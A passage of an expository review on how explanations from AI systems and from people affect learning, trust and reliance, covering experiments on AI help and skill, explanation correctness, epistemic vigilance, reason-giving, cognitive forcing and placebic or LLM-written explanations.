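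*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies of adults, with 1,222 people across three randomized experiments. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that would give the answer to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, and the group that had worked alone throughout solved 74%.

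Part of this gap may be an artefact of how the researchers screened participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment they screened people before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

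AI users were also more likely to skip the final problems in the first and third experiments. There was no penalty for skipping or answering wrongly, so some of the fall in performance may reflect lower motivation rather than less skill. People who have just had instant answers may find the same work more tiresome without them. Liu and colleagues tested people straight afterwards, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

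In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who reported mainly asking for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. This again fits the idea that hints help, but the people who asked for them could also have been more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on an easy pretest. The 37 people who had access to the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, clearly more than the 77% of those who never had access. Both groups worked without AI, so those who chose not to use it probably differed in ability or determination in ways that the pretest did not detect.

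Other experiments have found that AI help does no harm, or that it improves learning:

- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no help with mathematics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly from each other.
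- Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, but they too had chosen to do so.
- Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles at random among 124 people. In the final unaided puzzles, accuracy was about the same in every group, though people for whom help had been cheap took longer than the others. Those who had worked longer on their own before asking for help improved more, but this is only a correlation.

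The evidence from ordinary schooling is much larger in scale but less direct. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used 3.2 million records from an online mathematics platform to compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. The researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, but the time spent on word problems did not fall when students were supervised, which is hard to explain unless they were using chatbots when unsupervised.

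The randomized results show that the choice of tool can help or harm learning, but they don't directly show that the difference depends on who does the thinking. Fan points out that researchers have randomized whether people get an AI and what kind, but none of the studies Fan reviewed randomized how much of the thinking people did themselves.

### A theory of checking and learning

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves. Suppose a company says that its sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, but its only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. An AI assistant correctly concludes that the evidence is insufficient. Someone who only has to give a verdict can copy the assistant's without reading about the trial, so Trattner calls this task copyable. Saying which change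 to the trial would alter the verdict is a check-requiring task, because the person must notice who took part.

A check is a sincere attempt to apply the relevant rule to the evidence before reading the explanation, even if the attempt leads to the wrong answer. Copying a correct answer from the assistant does not count.

In a copyable task, people are more likely to check if they doubt the assistant. Trattner models their estimate of its reliability as

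$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\kappa\rho_0 + m}{\kappa + n}$$

where ρ₀ is the reliability they have heard about, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, m is the number of those that proved right, and κ is how many verdicts the initial statement is worth to them. If someone hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time, gives this the weight of ten verdicts and then sees 20 correct verdicts in a row, her estimate rises to (8 + 20)/30, or 93%. A warning therefore wears off if the errors never appear.

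The probability that she checks is

$$q = T + (1 - T)\,h$$

where T is 1 for a check-requiring task and 0 for a copyable one. The quantity h lies between 0 and 1. It falls as the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and rises with her confidence in her own judgment. Each check adds one unit of strength to her memory of the rule, and this strength fades over time. Reading the explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit.

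The theory implies that people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know to be fallible, even if a correct explanation follows every verdict. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. The theory also predicts that the difference disappears when the task requires a check, because people then have to look at the evidence however much they trust the assistant.

So far, only simulations support the theory. Trattner states that they work out the consequences of the model's assumptions and do not validate the model empirically. There are good reasons to doubt some of the assumptions. Beginners often learn well from worked examples, so reading an explanation without checking may teach them much more than the model allows. Doubt might also make people read the later explanation more carefully, and an assistant's reliability would then affect learning through careful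 reading as well as through checking.

The nutrition experiments only partly fit the theory. People who saw an explanation without a recommendation had to apply it to the meals, and they learned. But people who chose before seeing the recommendation did not learn, though they had presumably thought about the meals too. Trattner regards that case as outside the theory, which covers only explanations that come from an independent source after the person has answered. This restriction is reasonable, but it also excludes much of what people do with chatbots, which give the answer and the explanation together.

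### Learning to predict the machine

People who want to predict a machine have more reason to need a faithful explanation than people who want to learn about nutrition, because an explanation of avocados can teach nutrition without describing any machine. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithful the explanation has to be. In the study, 200 people saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had labelled A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the curve, which contained a peak for A and a valley for B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap over the curve to know where to look.

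The researchers randomly assigned people to heatmaps at four levels of correctness, measured by how much the highlighted area overlapped the stretch of the curve that decided the label. At 70% correctness, for instance, every heatmap lay partly over a neighbouring stretch that had no influence on the label. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's label after each guess, and then predicted its labels for another 20 without feedback. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time on average. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

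| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted the AI's labels less well when its heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, with no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small errors in a heatmap matter. With fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted very well while others stayed close to guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody predicted more than 75% of the labels correctly.

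Many people failed even with a perfect heatmap, perhaps partly because it showed where the AI's decision came from but not that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Participants had to work out this rule from the practice curves, much as the people in Williams and Lombrozo's experiments had to work out what the robots' feet had in common. Stating the rule in a sentence would probably have helped more participants, though Baer and colleagues did not test this.

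Some people predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern, so a good score in forward simulation does not guarantee that someone can say how the machine decides. People also could not reliably tell whether they had understood. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

Wrong explanations can also damage people's knowledge of the subject. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people who received incorrect explanations were later worse at recognising architectural styles on their own.

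In the experiment with the curves, the simulated AI was always right, so participants had no mistakes to foresee. The trainee at the bank has a harder task, because even if he could predict every refusal, he would need to know enough about lending to recognise which ones were wrong.

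## Why people ask one another for reasons

The woman whose loan application the bank refused wants to know whether to believe what the loan officer tells her, not to learn about lending. He could have misread her file, or he could be hiding the real reason for the refusal, and because she hasn't seen the file, she would struggle to tell which.

Anyone who relies on another person's word risks being misled, by mistake or on purpose. According to *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), this risk comes more from differing interests than from honest mistakes. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so it might even benefit us to trust their competence blindly. But listeners want to hear something true and relevant, while speakers want to have some effect on their listeners, and the most effective thing to say may be false.

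### How listeners protect themselves

Sperber and colleagues propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, that guard against misinformation. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber describe two as the most important. The first is judging the speaker's competence and goodwill. Three-year-olds can already do this a little, and children learn to distrust malicious informants between the ages of three and six. The second is checking whether a new claim fits what the listener already believes. If a trusted person says something that doesn't fit, the listener has to lose some confidence in either that person or the old belief, and usually makes the easier change.

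Some psychologists think people are much more gullible than this. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, participants read statements about the meaning of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal then told them whether each statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people first accept whatever they are told and reject it only afterwards, if they have attention to spare. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

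On this account, vigilance is compatible with trust. People on a crowded street can trust one another not to collide largely because they are all watching where they go. They pay a little attention to everyone's path, and more when somebody behaves oddly.

### Reasoning as a way past distrust

Vigilance can also lead people to reject the truth. Suppose the officer truthfully tells the applicant that the bank treated her like everyone else, and she doesn't believe him. He could try to strengthen his authority, perhaps by mentioning his 20 years in lending. Or he could start from facts she already accepts, such as her salary and monthly repayments, and show her that they lead to a refusal under the bank's rules. She can then judge the argument without having to trust him about the conclusion.

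Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments that others produce. The more usual view is that it helps individuals to think better on their own. People and animals draw most of their conclusions without knowing how, and Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" only for cases where a person is aware of both a conclusion and grounds for accepting it. Nagel (2013), in *The social value of reasoning*, describes the problem that reasoning solves, which is that false signals are easy to produce in speech. A weak peacock cannot grow a magnificent tail, but a false sentence is as easy to say as a true one. If listeners had no way to tell true sentences from false ones, they might do better to ignore speech.

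In *The Function of Reason*, Sperber (2017) describes a second function of reasoning besides persuasion, which is to justify oneself. People need others to cooperate with them, so they give reasons for what they have done to show that they are reliable and will have similarly good reasons in future. Sperber also complains that many readers took the theory to mean that reasoning is a tool for manipulation. He says that would make no evolutionary sense, because people would stop listening to arguments if listening left them worse off.

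If the theory is right, people should look mostly for arguments on their own side, judge other people's arguments fairly well, and reason better in a discussion than alone. The most striking evidence is for the last prediction and comes from the Wason selection task, a standard reasoning puzzle. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. They have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, but in groups the figure reached 80%.

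The discussion itself must have produced many of the right answers, rather than the cleverest member of each group simply telling the others. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle alone, a random group of five has only a 41% chance of including anyone who can. Mercier and Sperber also cite transcripts in which most participants changed their minds only once the others had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Paying people for right answers makes little difference.

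Plenty of evidence shows that people search one-sidedly for arguments. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, or myside bias, and it affects intelligent and open-minded people too. It weakens when people attack someone else's view. In one experiment, nearly all the mock jurors could find arguments against a verdict that was not their own. On how people judge arguments, Petty and Cacioppo found in 1979 that strong arguments for a new university exam persuaded the students who would have to take it much more than weak arguments did. But most of these results are older than the theory of Mercier and Sperber, who reinterpreted them to fit it, so they support it less strongly than successful new predictions would.

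Answers to a sum about a horse are harder for the theory to explain. A man buys a horse for, say, £60 and sells it for £70, then buys it back for £80 and sells it again for £90. He has made £20, but some people subtract £10 because he bought the horse back for more than he sold it for. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who had made this mistake stuck to it when they saw the correct calculation, and changed their minds only if the explanation also dealt with what had misled them. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) answer that this was not a group discussion, and that their theory doesn't require people always to be able to explain a correct answer convincingly. They concede that the theory would be in trouble if such failures were more common than successes. The result suggests that a correct argument may fail to persuade if it doesn't address the listener's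 mistake. This fits the finding by Buçinca and colleagues that people learned more from explanations that addressed a likely error.

In the same replies, Mercier and Sperber report preliminary results from a test of whether people judge an argument separately from the person who makes it. Participants read equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how good they thought the arguments were. Mercier and Sperber compare this to a mathematical proof, which is just as convincing to a competent reader if a scoundrel wrote it. But people often cannot check the premises of an everyday argument as they can check the steps of a proof. An applicant who does not know whether the bank has a 40% limit, for example, still has to take the officer's word for it.

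### Does the bias help anyone?

The philosopher Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, likes the idea that reasoning is social but doubts that this explains myside bias. He can see why a speaker would benefit from making listeners believe whatever suits her. But myside bias only helps her make them believe what she already believes, and he asks how that benefits her.

Dogramaci considers what evidence each side has. If two people have the same evidence about tomorrow's weather and disagree, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misjudged it, so she gains nothing on average by winning. If she knows that she has better evidence, she can share it and has no need for bias. If she has better evidence without knowing it, pushing her view might help, but the same habit would make her push just as hard when her evidence is worse. In reply to a draft, Mercier argued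 that it is best for both people to start by assuming they are right and then let the listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci sees no reason to think that stubborn people find the truth together faster than people who give way more easily.

Mercier and Sperber's best answer is probably the division of labour. In their book *The Enigma of Reason*, two engineers must choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. If each builds the case for one design and they then debate, each has to find only half the arguments. Dogramaci grants that this may work for bridges or long mathematical proofs, but points out that the considerations in most everyday choices aren't hard to find, and that people usually miss them because of myside bias itself. He also asks why reasoning should have evolved only for social use, when an early human hunting alone could surely have benefited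 from reasoning well.

Dogramaci's objection to the justificatory function applies more directly to the loan applicant. Mercier and Sperber say that the reasons people give are often not what caused their decisions, but ones they sincerely make up afterwards and choose because they sound acceptable. Dogramaci cannot see how hearing such reasons would help anyone decide whom to trust. If the officer refused the applicant because he disliked her, she learns nothing true about his motives from his remark about her debts.

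These disputes about evolution are unsettled, and Nagel warns against tying the value of reasoning too closely to its biological function. An ability that evolved for winning arguments could still be good for finding the truth. But even apart from evolution, Dogramaci's question about invented reasons needs an answer, because people constantly ask for reasons from others whose motives they cannot inspect.

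### What a reason commits the speaker to

One answer comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a loan officer refuses an application "because your repayments would exceed 40% of your income". That reason applies to every other applicant whose repayments would exceed 40%. By giving it, the officer commits himself to refusing them too, unless he can point to something that outweighs it.

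This commitment holds whatever his motive was. Suppose he did refuse her out of dislike and only afterwards thought of the 40% limit. The next week her neighbour, whom he likes, applies for a loan that would take 45% of his income. If the officer approves it and she finds out, she can ask why the limit applied to her and not to her neighbour. He might answer that the neighbour's brother has guaranteed the loan. But that reason is general too, and it further limits what he can do next, because she can come back with a guarantee from her sister.

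The reason also helps her plan. If she pays off her car and her repayments fall to 35% of her income, the bank can no longer refuse her for that reason. It might still refuse her, since refusing people above 40% doesn't commit it to accepting everyone below. But it would need a different reason, which she could also compare with its other decisions.

Much of this depends on conditions that often fail:

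- A vague reason rules out almost nothing. If the officer cites her "overall profile", he can treat the neighbour however he likes.
- A reason can be so detailed that it fits only one person, and then it says nothing about anyone else.
- Somebody has to be able to compare decisions. Courts publish many of theirs, but loan applicants rarely see one another's files.
- Inconsistency has to cost the speaker something, such as his reputation or a successful appeal, which is part of the point of legal duties to give reasons.

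The commitment can also be too strong. An officer may be right to refuse an applicant but give a bad rule as his reason, because he is thinking only of her case and hasn't considered people with irregular incomes. He must then either apply the rule anyway or go back on his word. Schauer accepted that decision-makers sometimes have good grounds for giving no reasons, and juries usually give none for their verdicts.

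An applicant who wants to hold the bank to its word therefore needs a reason with a clear scope and a way to see how the bank treats other people. It matters less to her whether the reason caused the original refusal, as long as the bank will stand by it. But if she suspects that the officer disliked her, she cannot learn whether she was right from any rule he announces afterwards.

### Explanations and the feeling of fairness

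People also care about being given reasons because this shows how the person giving them regards them. Researchers have studied this mostly at work, where employees often know little about how managers reach decisions and may have only the manager's explanation to go on. In *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) found that explanations had strong effects on both people's sense of justice and their behaviour, which included cooperation (such as working harder), retaliation (such as theft or complaints) and withdrawal (such as quitting). Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than after good ones, and more when the decision had practical or moral implications or affected people's relationship with the organisation.

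Excuses worked better than justifications. Researchers in this field use both words in a special sense (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005, *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*). With an excuse, the speaker admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it, as when the officer says that a new regulation forced the bank to lower its limit. With a justification, he accepts responsibility but denies that the outcome is as bad as it looks, perhaps by saying that the limit protects borrowers from debts they can't afford. Shaw and colleagues had predicted that excuses would work better, based on fairness theory, which holds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. If the bank had no choice, it could not have treated her better, so she has less reason to blame it.

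An explanation has these benefits only if people find it adequate and sincere. In several experiments, Jerald Greenberg found that explanations worked best when they gave detailed information about how and why someone had made a decision and when the speaker showed concern for the listener. A poor explanation can be worse than none. In one experiment, observers thought a diversity policy was less fair when they heard an inadequate excuse for it than when they heard no explanation. In another, people who received bad news with a polite message or an apology, but nothing of substance, felt more unfairly treated and more manipulated than people who received the news with no message. Placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no relevant information, evidently don't always reassure people.

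Excuses also have drawbacks. Participants who imagined a manager refusing their request liked him more if he blamed other people, but thought him a weaker leader. Customers who complained to companies responded better if the company accepted responsibility than if it denied it. Conlon and Murray, who ran that study in 1996, reasoned that people have already decided whom to blame by the time they complain, so an excuse comes too late.

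Many of the workplace studies only asked employees whether they thought a decision had been adequately explained, and people who already trust their managers may be more likely to say yes. In a survey of hospital nurses, those who had a good relationship with the hospital were more likely to believe its account of a reorganisation. Some of the link between explanations and perceived fairness is therefore probably due to trust making people more likely to accept an explanation. Experiments that give explanations to people at random avoid this problem, but they still measure how fair people think a decision was, rather than how fair it was. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR noted in its report on the meta-analysis that an excuse has to be believable, but people can believe a false one. If the officer invents a regulation and the applicant believes him, she may leave satisfied with an unfair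 decision.

### When a reason should raise trust

How much more should someone believe an answer because a convincing explanation came with it? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this depends on. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and let *R* stand for a right answer, *W* for a wrong one and *E* for a convincing explanation. Then

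$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(E \mid R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid W)\,P(W)}$$

The left side is the chance that the answer is right, given that the explanation was convincing. Suppose the adviser can explain 90% of her right answers convincingly. If she is a fluent speaker who can also make 80% of her wrong answers sound convincing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.72}{0.88} \approx 0.82$$

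Her explanation has raised the chance from 80% to only 82%. If just 5% of her wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, the 0.8 before the last 0.2 becomes 0.05, and the chance rises to about 99%. The figures are invented, but it may be easier to see why they differ so much by counting 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong:

| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Right answers explained convincingly | Wrong answers explained convincingly | Chance of being right after a convincing explanation | Chance of being right without one |
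|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 160 | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 720 | 10 | 99% | 30% |

The adviser is equally accurate in both rows, and her right answers sound equally convincing. The rows differ only in how often her wrong answers sound convincing too. When they rarely do, a missing or weak explanation is also a useful warning, because the chance that she is right drops to 30%.

How often a wrong answer comes with a convincing explanation depends as much on the listener as on the adviser. When a loan officer justifies a mistaken refusal, an accountant may notice that the officer counted a debt twice, while the applicant finds the same explanation convincing. A listener can lower the rate by asking for figures she can compare with her own records, or by asking someone who disagrees to look for errors. The adviser can raise it by practising her delivery. Suppose she is right 80% of the time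 and explains 90% of her right answers convincingly. If she learned to make 95% of her wrong answers convincing, a convincing explanation would lower the chance that she was right to 79%.

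## Whether explanations make people trust machines at the right times

Suppose the bank gives its loan officer a model that recommends approving or refusing each application and explains why. The officer makes the final decision, so he needs to trust the model more in the cases where it is more likely to be right. An explanation might help him do this by showing when a recommendation rests on bad reasons.

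Trust can mean a feeling or a way of behaving. Researchers measure the feeling by asking people how much they trust the machine, and the behaviour, usually called reliance, by recording how often people follow its advice. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured both, using people's own ratings and how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. The feeling and the behaviour can differ, because an officer with forty files on his desk may follow a model he dislikes, and another may say he trusts it but still check everything.

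### Judging reliance by the outcome or by what to expect

Many researchers call reliance appropriate if people accept a machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known. Suppose a loan officer receives two identical applications, the model predicts that both borrowers will repay, and he approves both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the officer was right to follow the model in the first case and wrong in the second, though he could not have told the two apart from their applications.

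Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate if people follow the machine when they can expect it to do better than they would, and otherwise use their own judgment. If the officer is right 60% of the time and the model 99.999%, he should follow it when he is unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. His expectations depend on what he knows. If he knows only the overall accuracies, he can do no better than always following whichever of the two is more accurate. He can do better if he also knows where the model tends to fail, just as experienced photographers know to override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

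What counts as overreliance depends on the standard used. Someone who is right 60% of the time does better by following a machine that is right 90% of the time, if she cannot tell when it is wrong. But a study that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance would find it in a tenth of her decisions. Many studies count this way, so they exaggerate how often people trust machines too much.

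Outcome-graded reliance can also be perfect while the decisions are poor. In an example of Fok and Weld's, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. They have an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly whether it is right. Each accepts its right answers and works out the other 90% alone:

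$$\text{Avery: } 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82 \qquad \text{Blake: } 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

Avery and Blake both rely on the AI almost perfectly by the outcome-graded standard, yet Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong. Fok and Weld therefore think researchers should look mainly at the accuracy of final decisions, and ideally aim for complementary performance, where person and machine together do better than either alone. Avery and Blake both achieve this with an AI that is rarely right, because they can recognise when it is.

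### What it takes to beat both the person and the machine

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for complementary performance. The idea is easiest to see with yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the officer never departs from an answer on which he and the model agree. Only their disagreements then matter. Suppose that out of 100 applications:

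- both are right about 70
- only the model is right about 15
- only the officer is right about 10
- both are wrong about 5

Alone, the officer gets 80 right and the model 85. If he could always tell which of them was right, he would get 95. Let *a* be the share of the model's 15 right recommendations that he accepts when they disagree, and *b* the share of its 10 wrong ones. His total is then

$$70 + 15a + 10(1 - b)$$

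To beat the model, he has to correct more mistakes than he introduces by overruling it when it is right. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive cannot achieve this. If he accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, *a* equals *b* and the total becomes 80 + 5*a*. This rises from his own score of 80 towards the model's 85 as he accepts more recommendations, but never exceeds 85. If the model were no better than he is, persuasion would gain him nothing.

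An explanation can therefore look helpful in an experiment just because the machine is better at the task than the people. Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap" in seven clinical datasets. When the algorithm is much more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians may correct it less, and the two together no longer outperform the algorithm alone.

### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

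Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the earlier experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions had used AI that was more accurate than people. In one of them, people working alone recognised deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. The explanations helped people, but the AI would have done better by itself.

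Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words or phrases, and for logic questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer.

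People shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence already did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. When they were also shown explanations of the recommended answer, they were right 88% of the time, so the explanations did not improve accuracy. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, these explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

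Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explanations of its recommended answer improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that these people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to be wary of it.

The researchers also tried showing people reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was less confident. People then followed its uncertain recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw an expert-written version of these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

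### Making people think before they see the answer

People may accept wrong advice because they don't study the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that users seldom analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. The researchers tested three ways of making people think, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

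The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Participants identified it this often:

| Help | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Recommendation and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Recommendation and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

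Forcing reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people followed from 64% to 48%. But when the recommendation was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Their overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary explanations, presumably because they also rejected some good advice. Every group with AI saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the overreliance came from the explanations and how much from the recommendations.

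Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and on wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse on the questions it got wrong, and this correlation is better evidence of a trade-off between satisfaction and catching mistakes. A company that chose the design users said they preferred might well pick one that makes them more likely to overlook mistakes.

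Some people may also benefit more than others. Among people who enjoy thinking hard, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at the easier task of finding the ingredient.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, an empty one should work as well as a real one. The classic evidence comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university library and asked to go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than they did, and otherwise as big. The shares who agreed were:

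| Favour | No reason | "because I have to make copies" | "because I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

"I have to make copies" doesn't explain why someone should get a favour at a photocopier, because everyone there has to make copies. In a study by Langer and colleagues, this placebic reason worked as well as a real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people start paying attention when a request inconveniences them. People who retell the study often leave out the result for big favours and conclude that any reason will do.

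Even the result for small favours is weak evidence, because each of those groups had only 15 or 16 people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculated in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that the 33-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just larger than chance might produce. The difference between small and big favours, on which the theory depends, has a standard error of 19 points and could easily be due to chance.

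Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more experiments at copying machines. Two of them included requests from the original study, and neither reproduced its results. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said they felt really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Folkes changed some of the wording, so these were not exact repetitions. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the original study famous.

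*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations make people trust software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got real explanations, ten got empty ones, and ten got none. One empty explanation was that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. All ten people given real explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine of those given empty ones and two of those given none. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues did not test the results statistically.

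Bad explanations can also reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classification system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. An explanation that clearly doesn't fit the case may be worse for trust than one that only states the obvious.

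In a larger experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025, *Beyond Satisfaction*) compared what people thought of explanations with what they gained from them. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age. One group also read an empty explanation, such as that starting at 70 gives this person the most benefits in the long run. Another group read an actionable one, such as that this person will live long and should therefore wait for larger payments.

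In ten more cases without help, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had read none. The advantage over empty explanations was statistically significant. The advantage over no explanation was significant when Shymanski and colleagues measured it by the bonus money people earned for accuracy, but not in years. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were actionable or empty.

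People were no more satisfied with the practice session when given empty explanations than when given none, so this was not a placebo effect. The experiment measured satisfaction and learning, which are not the same as trust or reliance, but it shows that a satisfaction survey may fail to distinguish a useful explanation from a useless one.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn any recommendation into fluent prose, which could help people understand it or just make it more persuasive. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people viewed diagrams explaining an AI's output, with and without text written by a language model. With the text, they felt they understood better and said they trusted the AI more. These self-ratings don't show whether the text would help people judge when to rely on the AI.

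*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found the same problem as Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their decisions became no more accurate. The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory and needs confirmation.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked whether a different kind of explanation would do better. They showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research, and they could open the two documents the AI had based its answer on. One group read explanations that argued for the verdict. Another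 read explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, for instance because the documents contradicted each other. A third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

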